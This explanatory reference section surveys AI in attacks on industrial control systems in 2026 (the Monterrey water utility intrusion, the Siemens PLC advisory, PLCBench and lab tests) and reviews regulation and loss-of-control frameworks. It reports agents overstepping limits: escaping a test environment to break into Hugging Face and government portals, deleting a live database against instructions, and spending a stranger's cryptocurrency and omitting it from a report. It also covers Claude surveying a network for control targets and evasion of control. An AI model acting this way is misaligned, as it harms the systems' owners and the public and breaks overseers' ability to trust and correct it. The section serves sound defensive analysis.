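Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole a vast amount of government and civilian data. One victim was the water and drainage utility of greater Monterrey, an area of about five million people. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them AI-written scripts, and described its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

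The intruder used two commercial AI systems: Anthropic's Claude to plan the work and write software for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. In January 2026, the intruder got into the utility's office network and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that links the office to the plant's equipment and can monitor and control that equipment. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial systems, but it identified the server as a valuable target and looked for a way in. The login attempts failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control network.

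Many earlier intruders had also started in an office network, but the one at Monterrey showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and no earlier interest in them. Claude made up for both within hours. In past attacks, knowledge of the industrial process was scarcer than access. Claude supplied only a small part of that knowledge. It recognised that a server mattered, which is much easier than knowing which setpoint to change and what will happen next. An experienced intruder would probably have recognised the server too, though Dragos thinks that doing so by hand would have taken considerably longer.

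It isn't clear what a successful login would have allowed. If the account could only view readings, the result would have been another data breach, but if it could send commands, the intruder would have had write access to part of a large city's water system. The case also doesn't test the bounded-harm argument, because the login screen stopped the intruder before any float switch, relief valve or operator had to.

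Investigators know about the AI's role only because they had the intruder's files. Victims usually have only the traces left on their own computers, and a script leaves the same traces whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI may therefore have played a part in other 2026 attacks that have no documented AI role. Dragos sells industrial monitoring and recommends more of it, but its main conclusion was that the AI models sped up the intruder's work without adding new ways of attacking industrial controls.

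Databases of AI incidents can make the attack on a Mexican water utility look more physical than it was. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classifies the attack as an incident because data was stolen, and explains that the failed attempt on the controls doesn't change that. A count of the monitor's utility entries would therefore include this attack, even though it had no effect on the water.

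In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign. Anthropic didn't report any attempt to reach the manufacturers' plants.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write software for use against Siemens controllers in the United States. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), calls this an active threat, "not a theoretical risk". But its statements vary considerably in strength, and most of those about physical harm are of the weakest kind.

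| Strength of the statement | What the agencies report |
|---|---|
| Observed | Attackers look for exposed controllers, develop and test AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools, and read and write data in controllers |
| Judged likely | They are preparing to disrupt infrastructure later |
| Possible | Halted production, safety incidents, damaged equipment, and effects that spread to connected systems |

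The statement about writing data is the most important and the hardest to interpret. The agencies suggest that the attackers may have been exploring, testing their software or preparing for later. Elsewhere they describe attackers who use read access to prepare for "future write operations", which suggests that any writing so far was not meant to disturb a process. They don't say how many controllers were involved, who the victims were, what the changed values did or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. NSA (2026), a press release from the same day, likewise introduces its list of physical effects with "could".

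AI has a narrower role here than at Monterrey. The attackers use a model to help write a script, then run the script themselves. The finished script is ordinary software with no model inside, like the software that opened breakers near Kyiv in 2016. This resembles the indirect path in which an engineer loads AI-drafted code, except that an attacker has no reason to test the code for safety.

According to the agencies, AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. They offer no measurement, but the Monterrey case also suggests this. AI probably helps attackers less with getting in, which often took little skill already, than with what they do afterward. So the agencies' main advice is familiar: take controllers off the internet, install security updates and tighten access. They also list safety controllers among the targeted products, so an owner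 can't assume that a protective system is safe from attack just because it has a separate job.

Neither this advisory nor the earlier one about attackers linked to Iran reports an AI-assisted attack that disrupted American water systems. The attackers linked to Iran disrupted real processes, but the agencies documented no use of AI. In the Siemens case, the agencies documented AI use and reported no disruption.

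### Has AI attacked a plant on its own?

In the spring of 2026, Dragos wrote that its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous AI to compromise or disrupt infrastructure. It accepted that AI makes industrial systems more visible to intruders already in the office network, but considered some of the public discussion hype.

That assessment still seems correct for industrial controls in early December. The Siemens advisory, which came later, describes scripts that people develop with AI assistance. A November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition also relied on CISA's warnings about AI-generated scripts, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security…* (2026). The coalition is an industry group whose founders include several sellers of industrial security, and it wants more money and attention for this problem. It would have had good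 reason to lead with a case of AI taking over a plant by itself if one had been public by then.

Attackers' use of AI has gone further against office networks. *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) summarises a new CISA guide about attackers who use AI to find flaws and breach networks "at machine speed". The incidents behind the guide affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The brief is an AI-powered digest of another outlet's story, so it is weak evidence for details. Its own analysis places the threat at Purdue levels 4 and 5 and in the buffer zone between the office and the plant, which is about as far as the intruder got at Monterrey.

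The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because few industrial networks are monitored. It is also unclear whether the attackers who warmed supermarket freezers in Europe used AI.

### From access to a lasting physical effect

Laboratory tests can show what an agent is able to do with a controller, which the public incidents can't. This is harder to establish than whether the agent can change a value, because a PLC can accept a change that has no lasting effect. An agent that can communicate with the PLC at the town's tank might change a number that the program never uses, or one that matters but that the program restores moments later. Or the change might make the water rise too high for a minute and then settle.

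*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this difference. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four physical processes and ran agents based on five families of language model against them. Each agent received network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful objective, but no information about how the controller organised its data. A run counted as a success only if the harmful condition lasted. A program with fixed rules decided this from independent records of the network, the controller and the process, and ignored the agent's own claims.

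| How far the agent got | Runs | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before it could read valid data from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Read data, but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 | 2% |
| Changed something used in controlling the process, without the lasting effect | 62 | 26% |
| Produced the lasting effect | 75 | 31% |

The agents had trouble communicating with the controller and sustaining their effect on the process. Many runs never established communication. Of the 142 that did, 137 changed something that mattered to the process, so choosing a relevant value was rarely an obstacle. Of those 137 runs, 75 (55%) sustained the effect. At least one run succeeded against each combination of controller and process.

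Agents succeeded at that last stage 64% of the time when they had a fuller view of the process, compared with 44% when their view was more limited. This complicates the scale of authority in the first section, where "read" is the lowest level. An AI system that only reads can't move a valve, but its data could make another system's write access much more dangerous. Owners who grant read access freely because it seems harmless might want to consider who else could get the data.

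The 31% was measured in simulations where the agents had access from the start, so it is not the chance that an attack on a real plant would succeed. Gaining access was the step that failed at Monterrey. The set-up includes only the agent, the controller with its simulated process, and the scoring program, so there is no operator to notice something odd and switch to manual. At a real tank, a float switch that cuts the pump's power could also stop an attack that succeeded in the simulation. However, models have improved quickly, and failure to establish communication looks like a problem that better models would solve.

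Two months later, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported much stronger results. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), AI models in the firm's isolated laboratory met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In at least one test, they started at the edge of the network, adapted when something blocked them, and reached the industrial part within minutes, a step that *PLCBench* leaves out.

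The 100% and 31% success rates are compatible because the two tests used different objectives, and making equipment move is easier than holding a process in a harmful condition. Eight scenarios is a small sample, and Booz Allen sells security services. Even so, the laboratory result makes it less convincing that autonomous attacks are lacking because models can't carry them out. Attackers may be unable to get the strongest models to cooperate, may not want to cause physical damage, or may have easier methods that work well enough. Real plants may also be better defended than the laboratory was.

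The same abilities are useful to defenders. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, PNNL estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. At that speed, defenders can test far more of their protections, but the estimate comes from the people who built the system, and attackers would benefit just as much from the time saved.

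### The controller that Forescout lost

In an experiment published in September 2026, the security company Forescout tested Claude on a more specialised task, adapting an attack that already worked on one model of PLC to a related model. Claude succeeded with a great deal of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied missing technical information. Forescout concedes that the same person could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

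The researchers then gave Claude a more ambitious task. While Claude was testing ideas for it on the controller, one of its programs permanently disabled the device. Claude had permission to use the equipment and hadn't tried to break anything.

An attacker who wants quiet, lasting access to a plant gains nothing from accidentally disabling a controller, and may be discovered because of it. The plant still loses the controller, whatever the attacker intended. In the 2017 Triton attack, the attackers' mistakes similarly shut down a Saudi plant. An unskilled attacker who relies on AI might cause damage unintentionally because they don't understand the plant's process well enough to foresee it.

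Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking the wrong action on equipment where failure has real consequences than in an agent independently deciding to attack a controller. The emphasis is surprising from a company that sells protection against attackers, but the experiment supports it better than it supports fear of AI attackers. The Claude models tested were not the most capable available by September, so the finding about how much help they needed is probably already out of date. More capable models would make fewer mistakes, but owners would also trust them with more.

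OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the experiment in the same monitor as the Monterrey intrusion. The hardware destroyed was a single controller. A count of entries would give this laboratory accident the same weight as the intrusion into a utility serving a major city.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in a supposedly "highly isolated" environment with reduced safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to obtain information for their task. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found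 that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that users download, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). Companies build products on those downloads, so a hidden change could have spread much further than the break-in did.

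Some critics were not surprised by the outcome, since people at OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told the models to attack things. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI raise money, because investors take them as evidence that the models are powerful. These are fair points about July, but they don't explain the later disclosures, in which agents were doing routine work. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce found agents looking for security flaws in data providers' websites during ordinary tasks.

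In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and gained access to non-public information. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI disclosed an intrusion into another Australian agency in October (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a model that had no funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report. The omission is more worrying than the spending for an owner who relies mainly on the agent's own account of what it did.

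Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026. Not every disclosure involves a break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes agents that read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission sites and public census data. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials and no changes to its systems. A total that includes such cases will overstate how often agents broke in.

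The public reports of these incidents concern data, accounts and software, and none describes an agent reaching a pump, a breaker or any other industrial control. The agents seem to have accessed what their tasks led them to, and those tasks were about information. An information task could still lead an agent to industrial controls, for example if the most convenient source of reservoir levels were a waterworks' exposed control panel. These cases can't show whether an agent that people had lost control of would deliberately seek out such equipment.

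The record also lags well behind events. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. With a similar delay, the public might still not have known in early December about a September intrusion into a control system.

### Damage by agents with permission

The evidence for Forescout's warning about authorised agents is stronger in office and cloud software than in industrial systems. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. It had been told not to change anything, but no technical control enforced that instruction.

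An incident at Amazon resembles the case of an engineer running a general-purpose agent on a computer with access to a plant. In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs went down for 13 hours in one region of China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let an AI coding agent make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed overly broad permissions and called this a human error, not an AI one. Both accounts can be true, since someone gave the agent too much access and the agent then used it in a way that a careful engineer probably wouldn't have.

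Neither mistake damaged anything physical. A database backup can restore nearly everything, but restoring a PLC's program doesn't refill a drained tank or repair a pump that ran dry. As of early December 2026, there was no widely reported case of a language-model agent with permission to operate a working plant causing damage or an outage there. The closest documented example, Forescout's dead controller, occurred in a test.

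Older kinds of AI have a longer record of physical harm. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car operating with the permission of its owner and the state dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. That accident caused more documented physical harm than all the attacks and unsanctioned intrusions in this section combined, probably because people have given authorised systems much more physical work. The agents now reaching engineering software have had much less time to make such mistakes.

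Some mistakes may also never be recorded as AI incidents. If an agent entered a bad setpoint through an engineer's account, the owner could reasonably file it as a configuration error. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, including how to report them. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. They also concern rogue agents, and an owner may not consider an agent rogue if it followed its instructions but used a wrong number.

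## Official limits on AI in control systems, 2024 to 2026

Governments have published a lot of advice about AI in control systems but few binding rules, and most of those rules apply to control systems in general. The most detailed advice, also cited in the first section, is the guidance that nine security agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025.

### What the nine agencies advise

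CISA and its partners advise plant owners considering AI to check first whether an established technique would do the same job with less complexity. The agencies don't oppose AI in plants. CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said it could make operational technology (OT) more resilient, according to Government Technology's *CISA, Partners Release Guidance on AI in Critical Systems*.

Their firmest recommendation is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be too unreliable and can present false information convincingly. An operator who trusts an invented pressure reading could create the danger the gauge is there to prevent. At the town's tank, this would rule out using a language model to decide when to cut the pump's power in an emergency, but not using one to suggest a cheaper time to fill the tank.

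The agencies also prefer that a plant send its data out to the AI rather than give the AI a standing connection into the control network. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no route to the controllers. This protection does not depend on the AI behaving well, but it suits only AI that reads data or makes recommendations. Software that writes setpoints needs a route back into the control network, as Google's cloud-based cooling controller did.

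For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise owners to limit how much it does without a person in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, and the AI may be too slow for some processes. If AI updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person should step in. This is looser than requiring a person to approve every action. The summary in NSA (2025), a press release from the same day, mentions a human in the loop only for "critical decisions", and owners have to work out which decisions those are.

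The agencies also say that every process using AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, because adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for it to fail. They want owners to decide in advance how poor the AI's results must become before the older method takes over. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, which would keep an agent's changes from appearing under an engineer's name.

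The document is not law, and it states that following it is voluntary. Both of its extended examples concern software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, so it gives less practical help to an owner who wants AI to move valves. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards mainly suit office IT.

### Other advice in the United States

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and governments. It recommends that owners account for AI in their cybersecurity and be open with the public about how they use it. A board that included the heads of several AI companies helped write the framework. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the board, and the department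 dismissed the members of its advisory committees, but owners can still use the framework.

NIST is developing guidance more specific to control systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short document of 7 April, announces a profile that builds on a voluntary NIST framework and will help infrastructure owners manage the risks of AI in both office and industrial systems. It emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and systems that degrade gradually. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within tested limits. One stated aim is to give owners more confidence to deploy AI agents, so the profile may speed up the transfer of authority to agents as well as make it safer.

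Also on 7 April, CISA and six other US agencies published their warning about attacks on American controllers. Their advice to take controllers off the internet is voluntary too. It restricts AI only incidentally, because disconnecting a controller stops both people and AI agents from reaching it over the internet.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which binds companies, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage the risks of these systems, test and document them, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign competent people to that oversight and keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

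These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that technical standards and other support would be ready. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its adoption of the change on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027, according to a table by the law firm DLA Piper. AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* gives lifts as an example.

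The Act's scope is also uncertain. Its explanatory text describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. On that reading, a neural network that detects burst pipes is high-risk, but one that runs the pumps may not be. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A controller whose mistakes can only waste electricity would probably fall outside both.

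The Act doesn't prohibit any of the five levels of authority. A high-risk system may write setpoints on its own if people can understand what it is doing, override it and stop it.

### Grid standards in North America

The strictest rules already in force are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American grid. The standards apply to the companies that own and operate the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States, where a violation can bring fines of more than $1 million a day.

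The standards sort control systems by how much a failure could affect the grid, not by whether they use AI. Owners of the more important systems must authorise each person's electronic access, remove it when it is no longer needed, and test changes to software. In principle, these requirements restrict AI at every level of authority, because even a tool that only reads data needs access.

FERC's staff looked at AI tools in their 2026 audits, and FERC published the results on 13 October. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that helps utilities comply with the CIP standards, reports that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by those standards. Companies generally controlled the tools but handled their access in different ways. The staff's examples were the ordinary assistants ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The finding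 suggests that language models are used beyond office networks, but it isn't evidence that they have write access. The audits were confidential and covered only "several" companies, so they don't show how common these tools are.

Existing cybersecurity requirements for the grid may restrict AI more than any rules written specifically for it. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a staff report that doesn't bind the commission, discussed grid control systems hosted in the cloud. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* quotes the report as saying it is "unlikely that entities can provide the measures needed to demonstrate compliance". The most capable language models run in their suppliers' data centres, so a company that used one as part of an important grid control system would probably struggle to pass an audit. A smaller model on the company's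 own computers would avoid this problem, as would a cloud model that only drafts code for an engineer.

The standards also have gaps. Ampyx Cyber explains that they cover most solar, wind and battery plants only if more than 75 MVA, very roughly 75 MW, connects to the grid at a single point of at least 100 kilovolts. California's home batteries together delivered several times that much in the 2025 test, but from separate homes on local networks. The rules therefore largely exclude the platforms that control such fleets, even though these platforms have some of the broadest automatic write access in the power industry.

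Owners also misjudge which rules apply to them. Suppose one control centre operates six plants of 300 MW each. Each plant alone would rate as low impact, but the centre controls 1,800 MW. A generation control centre rates as medium impact at 1,500 MW and has to meet stricter requirements. FERC's auditors found arrangements of this kind in which every operator had rated its own systems low and nobody had added up the combined capacity. The auditors didn't blame AI, but an AI service that runs plants for several owners would create the same problem.

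NERC has not yet produced a standard on AI. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), published in January, examines whether existing standards protect the grid well enough against emerging risks. In March, FERC approved stronger controls on remote users of low-impact systems to prevent a coordinated attack on many small sites (Federal Register, 2026). These controls would also apply to an intruder's AI agent, but they check who is connecting, so a supplier's approved AI service would pass.

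### Water utilities

American water utilities have much lighter obligations. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computers and automated controls, and to prepare an emergency plan. Utilities certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but don't submit the assessment. The law doesn't mention AI or restrict any level of authority.

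In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. A small waterworks that rents AI control from a supplier therefore faces fewer federal requirements than a large solar plant, although errors in controlling its chemicals could hurt people more directly.

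### Who has to report AI's write access

| Measure | Who must comply | Authority it restricts | Must owners report that AI can write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agencies' guidance, December 2025 | Nobody | Advises against control without a person in the loop, and against language models making safety decisions | No |
| US Homeland Security framework, 2024 | Nobody | No particular level | No, though it encourages openness |
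| NIST profile, announced April 2026 | Nobody | None so far | No |
| US agencies' advice on controllers, April 2026 | Nobody | Any access over the internet, by people or AI | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users of AI safety components | None outright, but people must be able to oversee and stop the system | Partly |
| North American grid standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Unauthorised access at any level, mainly to the more important systems | No, though auditors can ask |
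| US water law of 2018 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | None | No |

The "partly" for the EU refers to national registers, which will list high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. Most other high-risk systems will go in a public EU database. Authorities should therefore know which AI safety components exist, but outsiders may not, and the registers needn't record what each site allows its system to change. New York's order to its utilities is the nearest American equivalent.

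US incident reporting rules also leave a gap for harm caused by authorised AI agents. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyber incident at a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. But US law defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and an agent that enters a bad setpoint through an account its owner gave it has that authority. Utilities usually have to report a large power cut or a loss of water pressure whatever the cause, but the report doesn't have to mention AI. A researcher looking for AI incidents might therefore find no report of a tank drained by an authorised agent.

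The EU's rules should do better once they apply, because they cover harm caused by an AI system even if nobody broke in. Suppliers will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but the disruption must be "irreversible". Most power cuts end within hours, so many incidents that other owners could learn from may not qualify unless they also hurt someone or cause serious damage.

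### An update that lets a tool write

To compare these rules, suppose the town's waterworks uses a supplier's program that recommends when to fill the tank. A software update adds a feature, on by default, that enters the start and stop depths itself. The program has gone from "recommend" to "write alone within fixed limits", possibly without anyone at the waterworks noticing.

If the waterworks only sends data out, as the agencies advise, the new feature does nothing because it cannot reach the PLC. If the connection also carries commands and the program's account is allowed to use it, the feature works at once, and any limits in the PLC are the main protection. The agencies also recommend contracts that require suppliers to describe their AI features and let the owner disable them. A large utility can insist on this, but a town of 5,000 will probably have to accept the supplier's standard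 contract.

US federal law doesn't require the supplier or the town to tell anyone about the change. It might come up in the next risk assessment, up to five years later, if the assessor knows to look for it.

At an important grid control centre, the same update would be harder to miss. The CIP standards require the owner to keep a baseline record of the software on each system and to test how changes affect security. A new version changes the baseline, so someone has to examine the update. That person might still check only that it is genuine and leaves the security settings intact, not whether the program can now do more.

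A supplier can also change the program without installing anything. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a new model on the supplier's servers can alter a tool's behaviour while every item in the baseline stays the same. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* proposes that utilities reopen their approval of a tool whenever its permissions, connections, model or approval steps change, or the supplier adds a feature. This rule would apply to the update at the tank as well as at the control centre. But the rule is only a consultancy's proposal, and FERC's audit report didn't create a new standard.

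Smaller grid sites must now have documented controls on suppliers' remote access, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. These controls could show that a supplier had connected, but not necessarily that the supplier's AI tool had gained write access.

In the EU, the rules that apply from December 2027 will depend on what the tool is for. If it is a safety component, giving it control could count as a substantial modification, which would require the supplier to assess it again before releasing the update. If it only saves energy, the high-risk rules may never apply, even though the software can now run the pump.

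### The argument over human approval

The advice to keep a person in the loop is the most contested part of the guidance. Operators object that approval takes too long. ERCOT stresses that its staff must respond quickly to changes in supply and demand, and PNNL (2024) describes operators strained by the growing number of energy sources they must balance. If a person had to approve each response from a large battery, the battery would respond too slowly to serve its purpose.

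This is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for AI. Fixed rules already handle the fastest jobs, and engineers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. The control-room tools ERCOT describes only advise the operators. Many of the most important changes aren't urgent. A new program for the tank's PLC can nearly always wait until an engineer has tested it, so speed is a poor reason to let an agent load one by itself.

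The other objection is that approval becomes a formality, the "rubber stamp" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Outage reviewers in California have only minutes for each request, so this could happen even to conscientious staff. The agencies reply that, besides catching errors, oversight keeps operators trained for emergencies. That is true if operators work through the problem themselves, but they learn very little from clicking "accept" 300 times a day.

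Combining operator approval with fixed limits in the controller can easily be safer than approval alone, even if the operator checks less carefully. As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes 300 recommendations a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the operator catches 70% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous recommendation then gets through about every 11 days. If the controller also blocks 90% of dangerous values, one gets through about every 16 weeks. If the operator then relaxes and catches only 20% of what remains, one gets through about every six weeks. Real limits work only for dangers that an engineer has foreseen.

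Owners can also have an engineer approve the range within which the AI may change the depth in the tank, and review that range every few months, instead of approving each new depth. People then have far fewer approvals to make, each of which deserves attention, and more time to think about them. Google and Trane ran their cooling systems this way, and the approach is compatible with the agencies' idea of thresholds that bring in a person. It depends on the AI being unable to widen the range itself, so the strictest approval belongs at the top of the scale, where a system can change its own limits or the control logic.

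## Which access paths matter most if control of an AI is lost

A limit inside a controller works whether the AI sending it numbers is mistaken or working against its owner. Most other precautions rely on somebody still being able to correct the AI or turn it off. If nobody can, the harm depends on what the AI can reach and which protections work without its cooperation.

### Degrees of lost control

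The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines "loss of control" as situations in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent ignoring one instruction falls far short of this definition.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has tried to describe the range in between. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 publications, found 40 scenarios involving loss of control, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate an economic cost. They distinguish three degrees:

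- **Deviation:** the AI causes limited harm, and people can stop it at little or no cost.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great, and containing it is difficult but possible.
- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is permanent and affects all of humanity, as in extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is set at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a 2011 US assessment of national risks. Even the cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion. Eight of the scenarios are bounded, including two about critical infrastructure. In one of those two, an AI locks administrators out of essential systems, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

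The paper uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, although it was meant to measure them separately. A one-night blackout across a large region and a month without water in one city could therefore be rated the same. This is a serious weakness for assessing infrastructure, because nobody can go a month without water the way most people can wait out a night without power.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, looks at how AI systems behave rather than what the damage costs. It applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without authorisation, competently pursuing an unintended goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, for normal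 operation, to 5, when control mechanisms have fundamentally failed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) rated that summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, at level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. The rating is debatable because in one incident an agent showed three of the warning signs at once, which the scale lists under level 4, although level 4 also involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. The levels also don't account for what an AI can reach, so a deceptive agent in a payroll system could get the same rating as one in a waterworks.

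In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments have no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Infrastructure owners therefore have good reason to decide what an AI may access before they connect it.

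### Apollo's framework for limiting access

Stix and colleagues recommend starting with access because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. An owner can't settle that question, but can decide three other things:

- **Deployment context:** what the AI is for and where it works.
- **Affordances:** the means it has of affecting the world, such as a network connection or a software tool.
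- **Permissions:** what it is authorised to do with those means.

In the example of the town's tank, the context might be pump scheduling in a public water supply. A connection to the PLC is an affordance, and the right to enter new start and stop depths is a permission. An AI system needs both to change the water level. The five levels of authority in the first section mostly describe permissions, but an access path also includes the affordances that connect the AI to the equipment.

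Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and if complexity or lack of time makes the failure likely to spread. Critical infrastructure is one of their examples, but the danger also depends on the AI's task. An AI that transcribes old maintenance records at a waterworks is much less dangerous than one that runs the pumps. Stix and colleagues advise owners to ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider everything that affordance would make possible, and keep permissions to the minimum. They also want owners to plan for an AI that persuades staff to give it more permissions.

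The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses almost the same three factors, which it calls criticality, access and permissions, and names energy grids as a critical environment. It warns that pressure to deploy AI early can discourage companies from spending time and money on safeguards.

Owners still have to choose which permissions to restrict first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* suggests that they test the model on questions from its intended work and identify which permissions would let its wrong answers cause harm. If a model confused feet with metres, for instance, a waterworks might let it suggest depths but not enter them. The method finds only mistakes that come up in the test, and a model that conceals its aims might answer every question correctly.

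In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues don't expect limits on access to be enough in the long run. They predict that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control if something goes wrong. People may grant the access deliberately because it is useful, an AI may extend its own access by exploiting weaknesses, or both may happen together.

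Stix and colleagues think that most paths from there would eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction. That is correct if the yearly risk stays constant. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed 2%. The prediction therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI systems gain ability and access, which we can't determine from the argument alone.

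### Six classes of path

The table ranks six classes of access path by how bad the outcome could be if a capable AI were working against the people responsible for it. The ranking and entries are this reference's own judgements, and they do not account for how likely the outcome is.

| Class of path | How far harm could spread | Would switching off the AI end it? | Would operators notice? | Would independent safety systems still act? |
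|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised entry | To any site the AI can reach, though sites differ | Not if it has changed control logic | Often not, since few industrial networks have monitoring | Usually, unless the AI reaches them too |
| 2. Tools that write control logic | To every site that loads the code | No, because the program stays in the controller | Only if tests cover the fault | Yes, unless the same tool wrote their programs |
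| 3. Platforms that command many devices | Across a region within minutes | Mostly, though a blackout could outlast it | They would see the effect before the cause | Yes, but they may protect the grid by cutting off customers |
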